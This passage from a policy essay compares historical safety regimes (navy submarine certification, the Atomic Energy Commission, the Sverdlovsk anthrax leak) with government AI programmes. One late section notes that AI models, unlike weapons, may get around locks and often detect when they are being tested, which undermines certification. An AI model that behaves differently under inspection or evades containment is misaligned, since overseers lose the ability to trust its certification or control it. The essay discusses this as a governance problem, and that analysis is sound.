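Before a submarine can begin sea trials, a senior official must confirm that the offices agree, deal with any dissent, and certify the submarine. Certification depends on signed records of each weld, test and part, and a submarine with missing records fails however good the work was. The rules also appear in contracts with private shipyards, where a navy supervisor monitors the contractor's performance. Defence procurement can therefore make a company safer if the customer writes safety requirements into the contract and pays people to check that the company meets them.

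Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years, when the earlier rate would have meant about 13 losses, it lost one, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The comparison favours the programme because the earlier figure includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s, and it comes from Sullivan, an admiral defending his own service's record. Even so, a fall from 13 expected losses to one is hard to attribute to better boats alone, and it happened during an intense contest with the Soviet navy.

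In September 1985 the navy set up an independent office to audit submarine safety, and its audits found faults. The navy's chief engineer then ordered a wider review of the programme, which became more urgent after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. According to Sullivan, the review found that success had made people complacent and that they had started to treat firm standards as mere goals. To remind staff of what is at stake, the navy's yearly training includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

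Naval Reactors, the navy's reactor programme, had a strong reputation for safety well before the Thresher sank. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than thirty years and held a post in the Atomic Energy Commission as well as in the navy, so an admiral who wanted a reactor sooner couldn't simply overrule him. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, one of Rickover's successors credited the programme's success over 55 years to a culture of safety. Unlike SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors put development and safety under one leader. This worked well under Rickover, but it depended on a leader who cared about safety and had the power to insist on it.

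People in the submarine programme had a personal interest in safety that those in other programmes lacked. Sullivan noted that many designers and senior managers go to sea on each submarine's trials, so the people who approve a weld may depend on it a few weeks later. When the main risk falls on strangers, as it did at Palomares, officials may need outside pressure to be equally strict. The navy's choices fit this pattern, since it was much stricter about its submarines' hulls than about the explosive in their warheads, though an accident during missile loading would also have endangered sailors.

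### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run America's nuclear programme, including weapons production. In 1954 it also made the AEC responsible for promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* calls these duties "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the AEC's regulatory work, so it has an interest in contrasting itself with the AEC, but other evidence supports its judgement.

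Of the five cases, the AEC comes closest to a public-private partnership in AI. It did research in its own laboratories, subsidised companies' research and lent them nuclear fuel free for seven years, while the companies paid to build the power stations. Officials mostly wanted to keep American leadership in the technology, and the country had no urgent need for the electricity. In 1953 one commissioner, Thomas Murray, described a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would move towards it.

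The commissioners paid attention to safety because they knew that one bad accident could ruin the new industry. But they worried at least as much about regulating too heavily. One of them, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Seventy years later, Hegseth's list of barriers to military AI reflects a similar fear.

In 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to the AEC to build an advanced fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there without danger to the public, and doubted that the companies could settle the panel's questions in time. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway. Its rules let a company start building while safety questions remained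 open, provided it answered them before the reactor began to operate.

Critics fought the permit as far as the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the reactor's fuel melted. The accident released little radiation beyond the plant. The experts may not have foreseen this particular fault, but they were right that nobody understood the design well enough.

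The AEC's outside reviewers could advise but not stop anything. Opposition grew during the 1960s, and in 1972 the AEC opened long public hearings on the emergency systems for cooling an overheating reactor. Daniel Ford testified for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) quotes his surprise at how many staff in the AEC's own laboratories held similar views. As with the SRAM-A missile, people inside the programme had known about the doubts, but it took outsiders to make them public.

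By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted one agency to promote it and another to regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission, and its two successor agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the other agency took over research and development.

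The split removed an obvious conflict of interest but did not guarantee safety. Four years after the new regulator opened, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The regulator then paid much more attention to operators' training and to small faults that could grow into large ones. Congress also took twenty years to split the agency after passing the law that created the conflict. The National Security Agency now helps write AI tests and decide who has passed them, and the Commerce Department both promotes and tests AI. These roles raise milder versions of the same conflict of interest.

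### Sverdlovsk

Unlike American programmes, the Soviet biological weapons programme had no critics who could sue, testify or talk to a newspaper. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections, and it then secretly expanded its work on them.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Doctors a few kilometres away treated the victims without knowing about the leak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records, though two local pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples.

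The meat explanation lasted for years abroad as well, and some respected Western scientists found it plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then traced where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, the pattern a release into the air would produce. A senior scientist who defected said workers had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it before the next shift, but he wasn't there and no public record confirms his account.

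Secrecy made the accident more harmful and harder to learn from. An honest warning would have let doctors give antibiotics sooner, but it would also have exposed a breach of the treaty, so officials had a strong reason not to tell the truth. After the leak, the government moved much of its anthrax work to a remote site in Kazakhstan and continued the programme until the Soviet Union collapsed.

Rivalry contributed through a mistaken suspicion. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet officials apparently suspected that it continued in secret. Like the American belief in a large Soviet missile force in the 1950s, this mistake lasted because neither side could inspect the other's programme.

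### What separated the better records from the worse ones

| Programme | Who could stop the work | Who reviewed it from outside | What rivalry did | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The president and army leaders | Almost nobody | Fear of Germany started the work, which outlasted Germany's defeat | Scientists checked the largest danger, but the army did not warn neighbours |
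| US nuclear weapons | The president and defence secretary | Congress and occasional expert panels | The arms race favoured range and power over safety | No accidental nuclear explosion, but fixes waited for a decade or more |
| US Navy submarines | Officials who certify each vessel | Congress, with regular audits inside the navy | It did not prevent strict rules after the Thresher | One non-combat loss in the 40 years after 1963 |
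| Atomic Energy Commission | The commissioners | Advisers, courts, Congress and campaigners | Fear of losing leadership encouraged early approval | One permit granted against expert advice, then loss of public trust |
| Soviet biological weapons | Party and military leaders | Nobody | Suspicion of a secret American programme helped justify it | At least 66 deaths and 13 years of false explanations |

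The navy stands out because people who weren't responsible for the schedule could keep a submarine in port. The AEC's expert advisers had no such power, and the commissioners overrode them. Military control doesn't explain the differences in safety, since the armed forces ran both the best programme and the worst. The nature of the rivalry doesn't explain them either, because the Soviet Union was the main rival for three American programmes with very different records.

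Outside review helped most when reviewers heard from people who worked on the programme. Congress and campaigners rarely discovered technical faults, but they gave laboratory staff a chance to say publicly what they had already said in private. For a government AI project, protected testimony by its own researchers is therefore more valuable than another committee of senior officials.

Three of the improvements followed deaths or near disasters. The navy wrote its rules after the Thresher sank, the limits on nuclear weapons came weeks after the Thule crash, and the reform of operator training followed Three Mile Island. Officials who expect to learn about AI safety this way would need early accidents to be small enough to survive and clear enough to interpret. The Hugging Face break-in may have been such an accident.

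### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Engineers understood these hazards much better than anyone understands misalignment. The physicists who worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere could compare the rates at which the burning air would gain and lose energy, using pessimistic numbers. No one has an equation for the chance that training will give a model the wrong objective, so no one can do a similar calculation for misalignment.

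The difference is one of degree, however. In the late 1980s faster computers let weapons designers simulate accidents in three dimensions instead of two, and the House Armed Services Committee learned that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than their designers had believed. The panel also admitted that nobody could confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every possible accident. These experts had good equations and were still wrong about their own bombs for twenty years, so confident claims about AI systems deserve even more suspicion.

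Bombs and submarines also have no objectives of their own, so they don't try to get around locks or behave differently during inspections. Current AI models can often detect when they are being tested, which weakens any system that relies on certification. The nuclear programme's locks, guards and strong links were ways of containing a dangerous object or keeping it from the wrong people, as isolated computers and access controls are for AI. The historical record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about whether states will fund containment but very little about whether they will fund alignment, because none of these programmes had an alignment problem.

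Private companies did not lead in any of the five programmes. Companies and universities ran some of the American laboratories and shipyards, but the government owned the weapons, and nobody else could lawfully buy them. The navy could impose its rules on shipyards because it was the only customer for nuclear submarines. The Pentagon's recorded payments to OpenAI are a tiny part of the company's income, so the Pentagon would struggle to impose rules like SUBSAFE through its contracts alone. A law covering every customer would be closer to what the AEC's successor had. The AEC is the best of the five comparisons on this point, although it too began with knowledge that companies lacked. Today, AI companies know more than the government.

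The timescales also differ, since a submarine certificate covers a vessel that will serve for decades, while the Pentagon wants new AI models within 30 days of their release. Fast replacement gives developers more chances to correct a fault than weapons designers had in 1973. But by the time a year-long review finished, the armed forces would already have stopped using the model.

The choice of cases also limits what anyone can infer from them. These five programmes are well known because something went badly wrong, because a reform became famous, or because officials later published the records. Fewer historians study programmes that were careful, or careless but lucky, without drawing attention. Four of the five are American, which leaves out the British and French nuclear programmes, and the Soviet case is an extreme example of secrecy. People who study safety pick the navy because it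 is a standard example of success. Counting how many of the five did well would therefore not show how often state programmes do well.

The cases can rule out some sweeping claims. The navy's record proves that military bodies can put safety ahead of a schedule, and the stockpile's proves that they don't always do so, even after engineers have shown them how. But these conclusions come only from histories in which the worst accident did not happen. If the switch at Goldsboro had failed, the same weapons programme, with the same rules and people, would look far more reckless today.
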